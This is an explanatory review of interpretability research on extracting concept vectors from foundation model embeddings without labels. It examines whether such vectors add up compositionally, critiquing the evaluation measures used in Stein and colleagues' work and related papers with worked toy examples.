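# Whether unsupervised concept extraction from foundation model embeddings yields compositional concepts

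## What is a concept vector, and how are concept vectors found without labels?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. It turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Single entries in the list seldom correspond to anything a person could name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, therefore look for concept vectors, which are directions that combine many entries and stand for something recognisable, such as "red" or "striped". Unsupervised concept extraction methods find these vectors without anyone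 having labelled which inputs show which concepts.

People describe complicated things by combining simple descriptions, and ideally concept vectors could be combined the same way. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) open *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* with an example where this fails. They embedded photographs of birds with the image model CLIP and extracted concept vectors with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. One vector picked out white birds and another picked out small birds. Their sum should have picked out small white birds, but the photographs closest to it showed something else. The paper's figure shows only the top two images for each vector, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

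### Coloured shapes

A simpler case is CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of geometric objects. In the version that Stein and colleagues use, each image shows one red, green or blue sphere, cube or cylinder. Colour and shape are attributes, which are groups of mutually exclusive concepts about one property, and every image has exactly one concept from each. "Red sphere" is a composite concept because it joins concepts from different attributes. This version has six basic concepts and nine composite ones.

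On DebugML, where the same researchers explain their work in plainer terms, a concept is a set of symbols, so composing "red" with "sphere" simply means taking the union of two sets. Vectors have no union, and the natural counterpart is addition. The sum of the "red" and "sphere" vectors may or may not point to where the model places red spheres, depending on the model and on how the two vectors were chosen.

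To say how strongly a concept is present in an image, researchers compute a concept score, the cosine similarity between the image's embedding z and the concept vector v:

score(z, v) = (z · v) / (‖z‖ ‖v‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. Suppose embeddings had two entries, with "red" at (1, 0) and "sphere" at (0, 1). An image embedded at (3, 4) would score 0.6 for red and 0.8 for sphere, and so would one at (30, 40). Before comparing concept vectors with each other, Stein and colleagues also centre the embeddings by subtracting the dataset average. Without this step, features shared by all the images would make every pair of concept vectors look similar.

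Concept vectors are easy to get with labels. Averaging the embeddings of all the red images gives the labelled-mean vector for "red", and Stein and colleagues use such averages as their ground truth. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method, which trains a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random images. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

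Both methods need labelled examples for every concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) raises a more basic objection, that people can only test the concepts they think of and may miss the ones that matter for the model's predictions.

### What people want concept vectors for

Concept vectors can help explain a model's predictions. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a 2018 method, takes a class such as "zebra" and a concept vector such as "striped". For each zebra image, it computes whether moving the embedding slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the model's score for "zebra". The result is the share of zebra images for which it would.

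A single concept rarely accounts for a whole prediction, so other methods divide the model's score among several. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, study when the concepts' contributions, plus a fixed baseline, sum to the model's output. They examine in detail the case where a method rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of concept vectors and the model's last step is linear. They prove that in this case the typical gap between the summed contributions and the output is no larger than the error in rebuilding the embedding times a constant that depends on the last step.

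People also use concept vectors to build classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first converts an input into concept scores and then predicts the class from the scores alone, usually with a linear layer. Stein and colleagues give the example of identifying bird species from beak shapes, wing colours and environments. This design lets a person see why the model chose a species. But a linear layer can only add up weighted scores, which works well only if each score means the same thing whichever other concepts are present. If the vector for "small" actually tracks "small and brown", the classifier will misjudge small white birds, even if the vector does well on average.

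The third use is editing behaviour. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, change a language model's internal state R while it runs, by adding a concept vector v (R + v), subtracting it (R − v), or removing whatever part of R lies along it:

R′ = R − (R · v / ‖v‖²) v

Making a model more truthful this way should leave its other behaviour unchanged, which requires the truthfulness vector to encode little else. In the coloured-shapes example, projecting out "red" should preserve information about shape, but it will remove some of that information if the "red" vector also partly encodes "sphere".

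### Extraction without labels

The common unsupervised methods look quite different in their original papers, but Fel and colleagues show that they are versions of one problem. Stack the embeddings of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A. Then look for k concept vectors, the columns of a matrix V, and a matrix of coefficients U, so that UVᵀ comes as close to A as possible in total squared error. For a single embedding this means

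z ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The methods differ in what they allow the coefficients and the vectors to be.

A concept's coefficient can differ from its concept score. If two concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an embedding equal to the first can be rebuilt without the second, so the second concept's coefficient is 0, but its score is 0.8. The coefficients and scores match only when the concept vectors are at right angles.

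Principal component analysis (PCA) requires all vectors to be orthogonal but lets the coefficients take any value, positive or negative. It finds the k directions along which the embeddings vary most, and no other choice of k vectors gives a smaller squared error. Zou and colleagues use PCA to find a vector for a concept they choose in advance. They prompt a language model about how much of the concept each of a series of texts contains, and record the model's internal state at the last position of each prompt. They then run PCA on the differences between pairs of these states and keep only the first component, which they call the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough. The texts need no labels, but PCA does not determine the vector's sign, and in one test the researchers used 25 labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. *Why Representation Engineering Works*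 (2025) applies the same steps to models that take both images and text.

K-means clustering sorts the embeddings into k groups and takes the centre of each group as a concept vector. It minimises the squared distance from each embedding to its nearest centre. In the sum above, one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, so a red sphere belongs to only one cluster, which could be "red", "sphere" or "red sphere". ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, first cuts the images of one class into segments at three levels of detail. A segment is more likely than a whole image to show only one thing. ACE then embeds each segment separately, clusters the embeddings with k-means, discards segments that fit their cluster badly and ranks the clusters with TCAV. Stein and colleagues list their baseline as "ACE (KMeans)" but use embeddings of whole samples.

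Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can represent an embedding as a combination of several concept vectors, but allows no negative numbers in the coefficients or the vectors. Because the vectors can't cancel each other out, they tend to represent parts that add up to a whole. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of the images that a model assigns to one class. For "chain saw", the resulting vectors seemed to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. To analyse a new image, the method keeps the vectors fixed and finds the best-fitting non-negative coefficients.

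CRAFT assumes embeddings have no negative entries, which is true for many image classifiers but not for CLIP. Semi-non-negative factorisation allows negative entries in the data and the vectors, and requires only the coefficients to be non-negative. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) derives it from k-means by allowing coefficients that had to be 0 or 1 to take any non-negative value, which generally improves the fit. The paper's algorithm starts from a k-means solution and updates the vectors and coefficients in turn, but it may not find the optimum. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* (2014) proves that finding the optimum is NP-hard (no efficient general algorithm is known) even with a single vector.

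Dictionary learning typically uses a set of vectors, called a dictionary, that has more vectors than the embedding has entries, and requires that only a few have non-zero coefficients for any one input. Without this sparsity requirement, the problem would have infinitely many exact solutions. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work on word embeddings that expressed "apple" as 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT" and 0.42 "other". They apply the same idea to words in context, using non-negative coefficients and one dictionary for all the layers of the language model BERT. Fitting alternates between finding sparse coefficients for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current coefficients.

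A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheaper approximation to dictionary learning. Instead of solving a small optimisation problem for every input, it trains an encoder that produces the coefficients in one step. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the coefficient of vector i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)ᵢ

where x is the embedding, Wₑ, b_d and bₑ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the embedding as a constant plus the sum of fᵢ(x) times dictionary vector dᵢ. Training minimises the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 vectors on 8 billion internal states, each with 512 entries. They had two reasons for preferring SAEs to classic dictionary learning. SAEs scale to data of that size, and a stronger algorithm might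 recover features that the model itself has no means of reading. Newer variants enforce sparsity directly, for instance by keeping only the largest few coefficients.

All of these objectives reward rebuilding the embeddings under some constraint, and none involves attributes or composite concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings equally well, so we can't tell from the error alone which one is meaningful. In the coloured shapes example, nine vectors, one per composite concept, would rebuild the embeddings at least as well as six vectors, three for colours and three for shapes, but a person would call only the set of six compositional.

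Concept Transformer, which Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues present in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, is a different kind of baseline in comparisons of these methods. It learns its concepts together with a classification task, so its vectors are trained to help with classification and need not reconstruct the embedding. It can also use concept labels, which Stein and colleagues withheld to keep the comparison fair.

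### Names

An extracted vector is a list of numbers with no name. Researchers usually name it by looking at the inputs that score highest on it and deciding what they have in common. Stein and colleagues inspected the top ten images for each vector in their main experiments and the top twenty for further examples. They also tried using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, prompting it to caption each of the twenty images and then generate a name that was specific but covered them all. The resulting names included "Wrens" and "Birds with food in their beaks".

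People don't always agree on such names. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups of image segments in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Tests of composition, such as checking whether "white birds" plus "birds in hands" gives "white birds in hands", therefore depend on the names as much as on the vectors. If a dataset has labels, researchers can avoid this problem by checking which extracted vector best separates the inputs with a given label from the rest.

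### Datasets and models

Much of the evidence on composition comes from five datasets that Stein and colleagues use. They prepared small, controlled versions of three of them, in which every sample has known labels for two attributes.

| Dataset | Contents | Samples | Controlled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Computer-generated images of single objects | 1,001 | The same images: three colours, three shapes |
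| CUB | Photographs of birds | 11,788 | 261 images: three colours, three sizes |
| Truth | True and false factual statements | 4,127 | 1,125 statements: three topics, true or false |
| HAM10000 | Close-up images of pigmented skin lesions | 10,015 | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts from internet discussion groups | 18,846 | None |

The bird colours are black, brown and white, and the topics in the Truth subset are animals, companies and inventions. Stein and colleagues count four labelled concepts in that subset, the three topics and "true", and don't count "false" as a separate concept.

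They embed the images with CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and the texts with Llama-2 13B Chat, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Other work on concept extraction uses DINO and its successor DINOv2, image models that Meta trained without labels or captions. These models date from 2021 to 2023 and are much weaker than current ones.

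## What does it mean for concepts to compose, and how is it measured?

The idea that vectors should add where concepts combine has a precise form. Write R(c) for the vector that stands for concept c. Stein and colleagues call concept vectors compositional if, for two concepts cᵢ and cⱼ that can occur together, there are positive weights wᵢ and wⱼ for which

R(cᵢ ∪ cⱼ) = wᵢR(cᵢ) + wⱼR(cⱼ)

For concepts to compose, the vector for "red sphere" has to point between the vectors for "red" and "sphere". This rule doesn't apply to concepts from the same attribute, such as "red" and "blue".

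A companion definition covers single inputs. Suppose an image shows a set of concepts C, one from each attribute. The concept vectors decompose its embedding z if

z = Σ λ_c R(c), summed over the concepts c in C, with every λ_c > 0

Here the embedding of a red sphere has to be rebuilt from the vectors for "red" and "sphere" alone, without adding "cube" or subtracting "blue". Other methods also rebuild embeddings from concept vectors, but they can use any of the vectors. The weights λ can change from image to image, while the weights w are fixed for each pair of concepts.

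Both definitions build on older work. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) starts from the linguistic principle that a phrase's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. If an input x consists of parts a and b, a representation f is compositional when f(x) = f(a) ∗ f(b) for some fixed operation ∗. This is hard to check in neural networks because nobody knows in advance which vectors stand for the parts, and because the rule never holds exactly. Andreas therefore searches for the part vectors whose combinations come closest to the observed representations, and calls the average remaining distance the tree reconstruction error. The evaluator has to restrict the operation beforehand because, as Andreas proves, if every input has a unique description and the operation is unrestricted, some operation can bring the error to zero by acting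 as a lookup table.

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, define composition as plain addition, with no weights. They call a set of embeddings decomposable if each one is exactly the sum of one vector per attribute. Equivalently, changing red to blue must move the embedding by the same vector whatever the shape. This is a strong condition, because with three colours and three shapes the nine embeddings could span nine dimensions, but decomposable ones span at most five. Real embeddings meet the condition only approximately, and Trager and colleagues prove that averages give the closest decomposable set in squared error. The best vector for "red" is the average over all the red combinations minus the overall average, which is the labelled-mean vector after centring if every combination counts equally.

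Besides the reason Stein and colleagues give, centring matters because adding two uncentred concept averages counts the dataset average twice. Suppose the embedding of a red sphere is exactly m + r + s, where m is the dataset average and r and s are the contributions of "red" and "sphere". The uncentred averages for the two concepts are m + r and m + s, so their sum is 2m + r + s. Weighting the averages generally can't fix this, because each weight would have to be 1 to recover r and s, but the two weights would have to add up to 1 to recover m.

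### How concept scores add

If the vectors compose, so do the concept scores. Let cₖ be the combination of cᵢ and cⱼ. Its score for an embedding z is

s(z, cₖ) = z · (wᵢR(cᵢ) + wⱼR(cⱼ)) / (‖z‖ ‖R(cₖ)‖)

Split the numerator into two terms, then multiply and divide the first by ‖R(cᵢ)‖ and the second by ‖R(cⱼ)‖. The result is

s(z, cₖ) = (wᵢ‖R(cᵢ)‖ / ‖R(cₖ)‖) s(z, cᵢ) + (wⱼ‖R(cⱼ)‖ / ‖R(cₖ)‖) s(z, cⱼ)

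Stein and colleagues state this lemma with only wᵢ and wⱼ as the weights, although their proof derives the longer expressions. Leaving out the lengths can produce impossible scores. In the earlier example, "red" was at (1, 0), "sphere" was at (0, 1), and an image scored 0.6 for red and 0.8 for sphere. If wᵢ and wⱼ both equal 1, the lemma as stated gives the image a score of 1.4 for "red sphere", but a cosine can't exceed 1. The correct weights are both 1/√2, which give a score of 0.99.

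With the correction, a linear model can still compute the score for "red sphere" from the scores for "red" and "sphere" alone, because the weights don't depend on the image. One of the measures below relies on this.

### An example with four points

A two-dimensional example shows that two vectors can each be correct for their own concept while their sum is wrong for the combined concept. In the table, the last four columns are dot products with a vector for "red" at (1, −1.5), a vector for "cube" at (0.4, 1), their sum, and the sum of "red" and twice "cube". All four embeddings have the same length, so concept scores would rank them in the same order as the dot products do.

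| Object | Embedding | "Red" | "Cube" | Sum | Sum with "cube" doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Red sphere | (2, −1) | 3.5 | −0.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Blue cube | (−2, 1) | −3.5 | 0.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 |
| Blue sphere | (−2, −1) | −0.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −4.1 |

The "red" vector ranks both red objects above both blue ones, and the "cube" vector ranks both cubes above both spheres. But their sum, (1.4, −0.5), ranks the red sphere above the red cube, because the "red" vector also points partly towards spheres, and this outweighs the "cube" vector's contribution.

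Doubling "cube" corrects the order, as does any weight on it above 1.5. With a weight of 2.5, the sum is (2, 1), the embedding of the red cube. The definition of Stein and colleagues only requires that some such positive weights exist, so these two vectors count as compositional for the red cube. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 also puts the red cube first. This is a problem for anyone who adds two extracted vectors and looks at the top images, because the result can depend on the vectors' lengths, which don't affect concept scores.

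Some combinations still fail even when the weights can vary. Suppose "blue" is the opposite of "red", at (−1, 1.5), and "sphere" is the opposite of "cube", at (−0.4, −1). Rebuilding the red sphere at (2, −1) from its own concepts takes 1.5 of "red" and −1.25 of "sphere", but the definition doesn't allow the negative weight. Because "sphere" is the opposite of "cube", the same point is also 1.5 of "red" plus 1.25 of "cube", so the red sphere is represented as red and cubic. Stein and colleagues draw a similar toy case, in which "red" and "blue" together produce a red sphere.

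Conversely, concept vectors can sum to the right embeddings and still fail to pick out their concepts. If "red" is at (2, 5), "blue" at (−2, 5), "cube" at (0, −4) and "sphere" at (0, −6), every plain sum matches its embedding exactly. But the dot product with "red" is higher for the blue cube (1) than for the red sphere (−1). *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that additivity determines the vectors except for a shift, which is the same for all concepts in an attribute and cancels across attributes. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the vectors within each attribute to sum to zero.

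### What the measures capture

Stein and colleagues use four measures when labels are available. The table below applies them to the four points. "Tilted" refers to the vectors (1, −1.5) and (0.4, 1) and their opposites. The last row adds a direct check of whether an unweighted sum ranks the right object first.

| Measure | Tilted vectors | Labelled-mean vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, averaged over concepts | 1 | 1 |
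| Mean average precision for composites | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine to labelled means, averaged | 0.74 | 1 |
| Compositionality score (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0 |
| Composites that the plain sum ranks first | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The measures give different results for the tilted vectors and fail on different objects. The plain sum does not correctly reconstruct the red cube and the blue sphere, the only two that a sum with positive weights reconstructs exactly.

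ROC-AUC is the probability that a random image with a concept scores higher on that concept's vector than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. ROC-AUC tests each vector separately, so it can't detect a failure to compose. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with semi-non-negative factorisation on CLEVR, whose vectors average 0.907 on the six basic concepts but only 0.780 in mean average precision on the composites. The example is weaker than it looks because the average combines nearly perfect scores for shapes with only 0.79 to 0.84 for colours, and poor colour vectors would lower the composite score even if nothing else were wrong.

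The cosine to the labelled means measures how closely each extracted vector's direction matches the reference, so any flaw in the reference affects the score. If the four-point dataset had three red cubes for every red sphere, the average red embedding would be (2, 0.5) instead of (2, 0), and a method that found the untilted direction would be penalized. Averaging over concepts can also hide a low score on one of them. The tilted vectors' 0.74 is the average of 0.93 for "cube" and 0.55 for "red".

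Mean average precision comes closer to testing composition. For a composite such as "red sphere", a linear model uses the scores for "red" and "sphere" to predict whether an image contains a red sphere. The images are then ranked by this prediction. At each image that does contain a red sphere, precision is the share of images up to that rank that contain one, and average precision is the mean of these shares. Mean average precision is the mean of this result over all composites. By the score lemma, the model's task is easy when the vectors are compositional.

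A high value doesn't establish the converse, because the model learns its own weights and can correct for tilted vectors. When embeddings have equal length, any two vectors that span the same plane give the model the same information. Uselis and colleagues also point out that linear models can recover every concept correctly from embeddings that are not additive at all. A low value is also ambiguous, because it can result from vectors that represent their own concepts badly.

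### The compositionality score

The fourth measure asks how well the vectors rebuild the embeddings. For a dataset D of embeddings z, each with its labelled concepts C, the compositionality score is

min over Λ ≥ 0 of (1/|D|) Σ ‖z − Σᵢ Λ_{z,i} R(Cᵢ)‖

For each image, one finds the non-negative weights on its labelled concept vectors that bring their weighted sum closest to the image's embedding, then averages the remaining distances across images. Stein and colleagues credit the measure to Andreas, but Andreas optimises the part vectors themselves and shares them across all inputs. Stein and colleagues take the vectors from the extraction method, because that is what they are evaluating, and refit the weights for every image. "Red" can therefore have ten times as much weight in one image as in another without worsening the score. A weight can also be zero, although the definition of decomposition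 requires it to be positive. With the tilted vectors, for example, the best reconstruction of the red sphere gives "red" a weight of about 1.08 and "sphere" a weight of zero.

The score is a distance, so it grows with the embeddings. Doubling every number in a dataset doubles it. Values from different datasets or models are therefore not comparable, and even within one dataset a score means little without reference points. Stein and colleagues supply two, the labelled-mean vectors and random vectors:

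| Measure | Vectors | CLEVR | CUB subset | Truth subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | Labelled means | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Mean average precision | Random | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |
| Compositionality score | Labelled means | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 |
| Compositionality score | Random | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 |

On CLEVR, the labelled means leave 36% less error than random vectors. The reduction is 15% for the birds and 14% for the factual statements. Most of the remaining error is variation that the two labelled attributes can't account for, at least not additively. A photograph of a bird, for example, also has a background, a pose and a species. The usable range of the error is narrow on these two datasets. The range of mean average precision is also narrow on the statements, where the labelled means get less than a third of the way from random vectors to a perfect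 score. Stein and colleagues call the labelled means "reasonably compositional" on all three datasets, which is generous for the factual statements.

Dividing the error by a baseline is an established way to correct for scale. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides Andreas's error by the error for randomly assigned attributes, on the grounds that some representations are easier to decompose than others regardless of the attributes.

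A subtler difficulty is that the labelled means don't get the lowest, and so best, compositionality score. On the Truth subset they score 3.743, while k-means scores 3.727, dictionary learning 3.708, and Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), the method Stein and colleagues propose, 3.689. CCE also scores lower than the labelled means on the birds, at 0.459 compared with 0.462. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the extracted concepts are more compositional than the ground truth.

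Other vectors can score lower than the labelled means because Trager and colleagues' proof that averages are optimal applies to squared errors and plain sums, whereas the score uses unsquared distances and separate weights for each image. Suppose three images share a single concept and have embeddings (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average points along (2, 1), and rebuilding the images from that direction leaves a mean error of 0.60. The direction (1, 0) leaves a mean error of 0.33, because it fits two images perfectly and the third not at all. A lower score than that of the labelled means is therefore not evidence that a vector represents its concept better.

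### Which vector counts as "red"?

All four measures require first deciding which extracted vector stands for which label. In their ROC-AUC tables for CLEVR, Stein and colleagues report the highest value that any extracted vector reaches for each label, so a method that extracts more vectors has more chances of a good match. With its published settings, CCE extracts nine vectors for the six labels in CLEVR, twenty for the six labels in the bird subset, and nine for the four labels in the Truth subset.

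Choosing the best match for each label can also select conjunction vectors, which each represent a composite concept such as "red sphere". Suppose the nine combinations of color and shape are equally common, and a vector ranks all red spheres at the top and everything else at random. A third of the red objects are spheres and rank above every object that isn't red, while the other two thirds rank above half of the non-red objects on average. The vector's ROC-AUC for "red" is therefore 0.67, and by the same reasoning it is 0.67 for "sphere". If a method found nothing better, this vector could be chosen for both labels, and adding it to itself would work for red spheres but be useless for red cubes.

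### Shuffled labels and unseen combinations

The measures above evaluate the vectors on combinations that are already in the data. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) tests combinations left out of the fitting step. Guo, Xue and colleagues took 2,458 sentences from dialogues, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts such as "location" or "genre", and averaged the sentence embeddings for each of the 90 concept combinations. They then left out one combination, fitted one vector per concept to the rest by least squares, and predicted the missing embedding by adding the vectors for its concepts. They repeated the procedure 100 times with shuffled labels.

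Cosine similarity is hard to interpret without the shuffled-label comparison. For an untrained version of the language model BERT, the predicted and actual embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.988, which looks like nearly perfect additivity, but shuffled labels gave the same score. An untrained model gives all sentences almost the same embedding, so almost any prediction is close. Trained models have a milder form of this problem. Llama-2 7B scored 0.94 and the sentence-embedding model SBERT scored 0.78, but shuffled labels gave 0.82 and 0.49 respectively, so the correct labels helped SBERT more. Consistent with this, the actual embedding was among the five nearest to the prediction for 59% of combinations with SBERT and 52% with Llama.

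Andreas found the same difficulty in a different setting. He trained 100 pairs of networks to play a game in which a speaker describes two objects to a listener by sending a short string of symbols. Codes that his measure rated as more compositional tended to come from pairs that played worse. Many of these codes were trivial, such as one in which the speaker sends the same message whatever the objects are. Such a code is easy to reconstruct from parts because the message never varies. Low reconstruction error is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the representation distinguishes the concepts.

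None of these tests measures whether inserting two concept vectors together changes a model's behaviour by the sum of their individual effects, which is a separate property.

### Composition and disentanglement

Disentanglement, a long-standing goal in representation learning, overlaps in meaning with composition. Stein and colleagues use disentanglement to mean that concepts can be told apart in embedding space, and composition to describe how they combine. They cite earlier experiments as evidence that the two properties need not be correlated. The tilted vectors fit this account, since they separate red from blue and cube from sphere without error but still don't add correctly.

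Trager and colleagues, however, prove that disentanglement and compositionality are nearly equivalent under a much stricter definition of disentanglement. This definition requires the embedding space to split into one subspace per attribute, such that swapping an attribute's values, for example exchanging red and blue everywhere, linearly transforms only that attribute's subspace. Any set of embeddings that meets the definition is decomposable, and any decomposable set that spans as many dimensions as it can meets the definition. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the stricter definition already includes composition, which is an additional requirement if disentangled only means that concepts are separately readable.

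### Where addition is the wrong rule

Some concepts don't combine by adding. Stein and colleagues mention "hot dog", which has little to do with "hot" or "dog", and Guo and colleagues add phrasal verbs such as "give up" and sarcastic remarks. A large reconstruction error is the correct result for such a phrase, not a defect in the vectors. Andreas compared his measure with human ratings of how compositional two-word phrases are, in which "gravy train" scores low and "graduate student" scores high. The phrases with the smallest errors included "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the largest included "lip service" and "nest egg". The correlation between errors and ratings was only −0.34, so the error for a single phrase is at best a rough guide to how compositional it is.

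Context can also shift a word's meaning without replacing it. In the text embeddings that Trager and colleagues study, "house" influences the meaning of "green" in "a photo of a green house". They computed a vector for "green" by averaging over several objects, then added it to the vector for "house". When they passed the sum to an image generator, "green" meant only the colour. The sum arguably represents the two separate concepts better than the model's own embedding of the phrase, but it is a less accurate account of what the model computes. Which property matters more depends on whether the goal is to control the model or explain it.

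Stein and colleagues treat a composite as a flat set, so "small (blue car)" and "(small blue) car" both become the set of "small", "blue" and "car" and must share one vector. The brackets matter whenever one concept changes how another applies. A small elephant, for instance, is small for an elephant but is still a large animal. Andreas notes that addition also doesn't record which property belongs to which object. In his game, he replaced it with an operation of the form Aθ + Bθ′, where A and B are matrices fitted to the data, so that the order of the parts matters. The coloured shapes avoid both complications because each image has a single object whose colour and shape don't affect each other.

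## Do foundation models' embeddings add up across attributes?

An extraction method can find concept vectors that add up only if the embeddings are roughly additive. With labelled data, researchers can check this before extracting anything by averaging the embeddings that share each label, adding these averages, and seeing how close the sums come to the real embeddings.

### Averages of labelled images

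Stein and colleagues ran a check of this kind first. For composites, mean average precision with the labelled means was near-perfect on CLEVR (1.000 in the paper's table, 0.971 in its text), lower on the birds and lowest on the factual statements.

Random vectors scored 0.568 on CLEVR, whereas ranking the images at random would score only about 0.11 if the nine composites are equally common. Since even random vectors partly separate the composites, some of the high score probably reflects how distinct the images are rather than how well their embeddings add.

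Stein and colleagues also compared the centred averages with one another. On all three datasets, averages from different attributes were roughly orthogonal, with cosines near zero, but averages from the same attribute were not. Centring would produce the second result even if the embeddings were noise. The centred averages for three equally common colours, for example, sum to zero, so they can't all be at right angles. If they also have the same length, every pair has a cosine of exactly −0.5.

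The near-zero cosines between attributes are more informative, but attributes can be orthogonal without being additive. The embeddings of a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere are additive if the four points form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the colour and shape directions are also orthogonal. But the averages can be orthogonal even when the points don't form a parallelogram, as with the corners of a symmetrical trapezium, because averaging hides whatever is specific to one combination.

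### How much a sum can rebuild

Uselis and colleagues measured what the sums leave out, in the experimental half of their 2026 paper on vision embedding models. They tested more than two dozen models with between 22 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Some were CLIP and similar models trained on captioned images (OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, SigLIP), and others were three generations of DINO. The three main datasets contain every combination of their attributes exactly once:

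| Dataset | Contents | Attributes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat coloured shapes | 6, including colour, size and position | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Photographs of real objects | 7, including colour, shape and camera height | 64,800 |
| PUG-Animal | Rendered animals | 4: animal, background, size, texture | 39,168 |

Because the grids are complete, the best vectors to add are the centred labelled means. Adding one vector per attribute gives a prediction for each embedding z, and the quality of the predictions is

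R² = 1 − Σ ‖z − Σᵢ uᵢ‖² / Σ ‖z − z̄‖²

where the uᵢ are the vectors for the concepts in the image and z̄ is the average embedding. R² is 1 if the sums are exact and 0 if they do no better than predicting the average every time.

Embeddings also encode things that nobody labelled, so before calculating R², Uselis and colleagues train linear classifiers for the labelled concepts and keep only the part of each embedding that these classifiers use. They then whiten the results, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, because otherwise a single dominant attribute can produce a high R². In a two-dimensional example they constructed, embeddings with no information about the second of two attributes had an R² of 0.991, which whitening lowered to 0.564.

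On the real datasets, the pretrained models' whitened R² was between 0.4 and 0.6. An untrained network scored between 0.12 and 0.42 across the datasets, and every pretrained model scored higher than it did on the same dataset. Uselis and colleagues describe this as partial linear factorisation, which seems right. But the constructed example scored in the same range with one attribute missing altogether, so a value around 0.5 could mean that every attribute is about half additive, or that some add almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

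The cosines agree with those on CLEVR. Their absolute values averaged about 0.09 to 0.12 between attributes and 0.53 to 0.55 within them. In the untrained network, the average between attributes was 0.32. Training therefore seems to reduce the overlap between attributes, and their near-orthogonality isn't just a by-product of having hundreds of dimensions.

The figure within attributes is again partly due to arithmetic, since an attribute with only two concepts must score 1. The contrast is much weaker on ImageNet-AO, where each image has one of 80 nouns and one of 80 adjectives. For one CLIP model, the cosines averaged 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

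Some attributes take up very few dimensions. In one OpenCLIP model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the vectors for the six sizes in dSprites. Small and large lie at opposite ends of a line, so after centring, the vector for a size near the middle is close to zero. No extraction method could find a direction for "medium-sized" in this model, even though it represents size cleanly.

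Uselis and colleagues also found that models with more additive embeddings (a higher R²) tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar combinations. They trained one linear classifier per attribute on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. The relationship appeared on all three datasets, and the untrained network had the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy. It also appeared when they replaced the trained classifiers with CLIP's embeddings of phrases such as "A picture of a small object". However, R² and accuracy aren't independent, because the classifiers define the space in which R² is calculated, so bad classifiers could lower both.

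### Why embeddings are only partly additive

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, looked for the cause by training image classifiers from scratch on chosen combinations of two attributes. Adding more images of the same combinations helped little. Accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations with four times as many images.

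More combinations did help, and the networks changed in stages. When the training images covered fewer than 10% of the combinations, the networks' internal features didn't even separate the concepts reliably. Between roughly 25% and 75%, a linear classifier could read every concept from the features, but additivity was only starting to appear. Above 75%, R² rose past 0.8 and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets. (This R² involves no whitening, so it isn't comparable with the 0.4 to 0.6 above.)

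Web data falls far short of such coverage. Uselis and colleagues counted noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images used to train CLIP-like models, and found that most pairs never occurred. Even plausible pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or absent. This gap would explain why large pretrained models are only partly additive, but experiments on small classifiers can't establish that it does.

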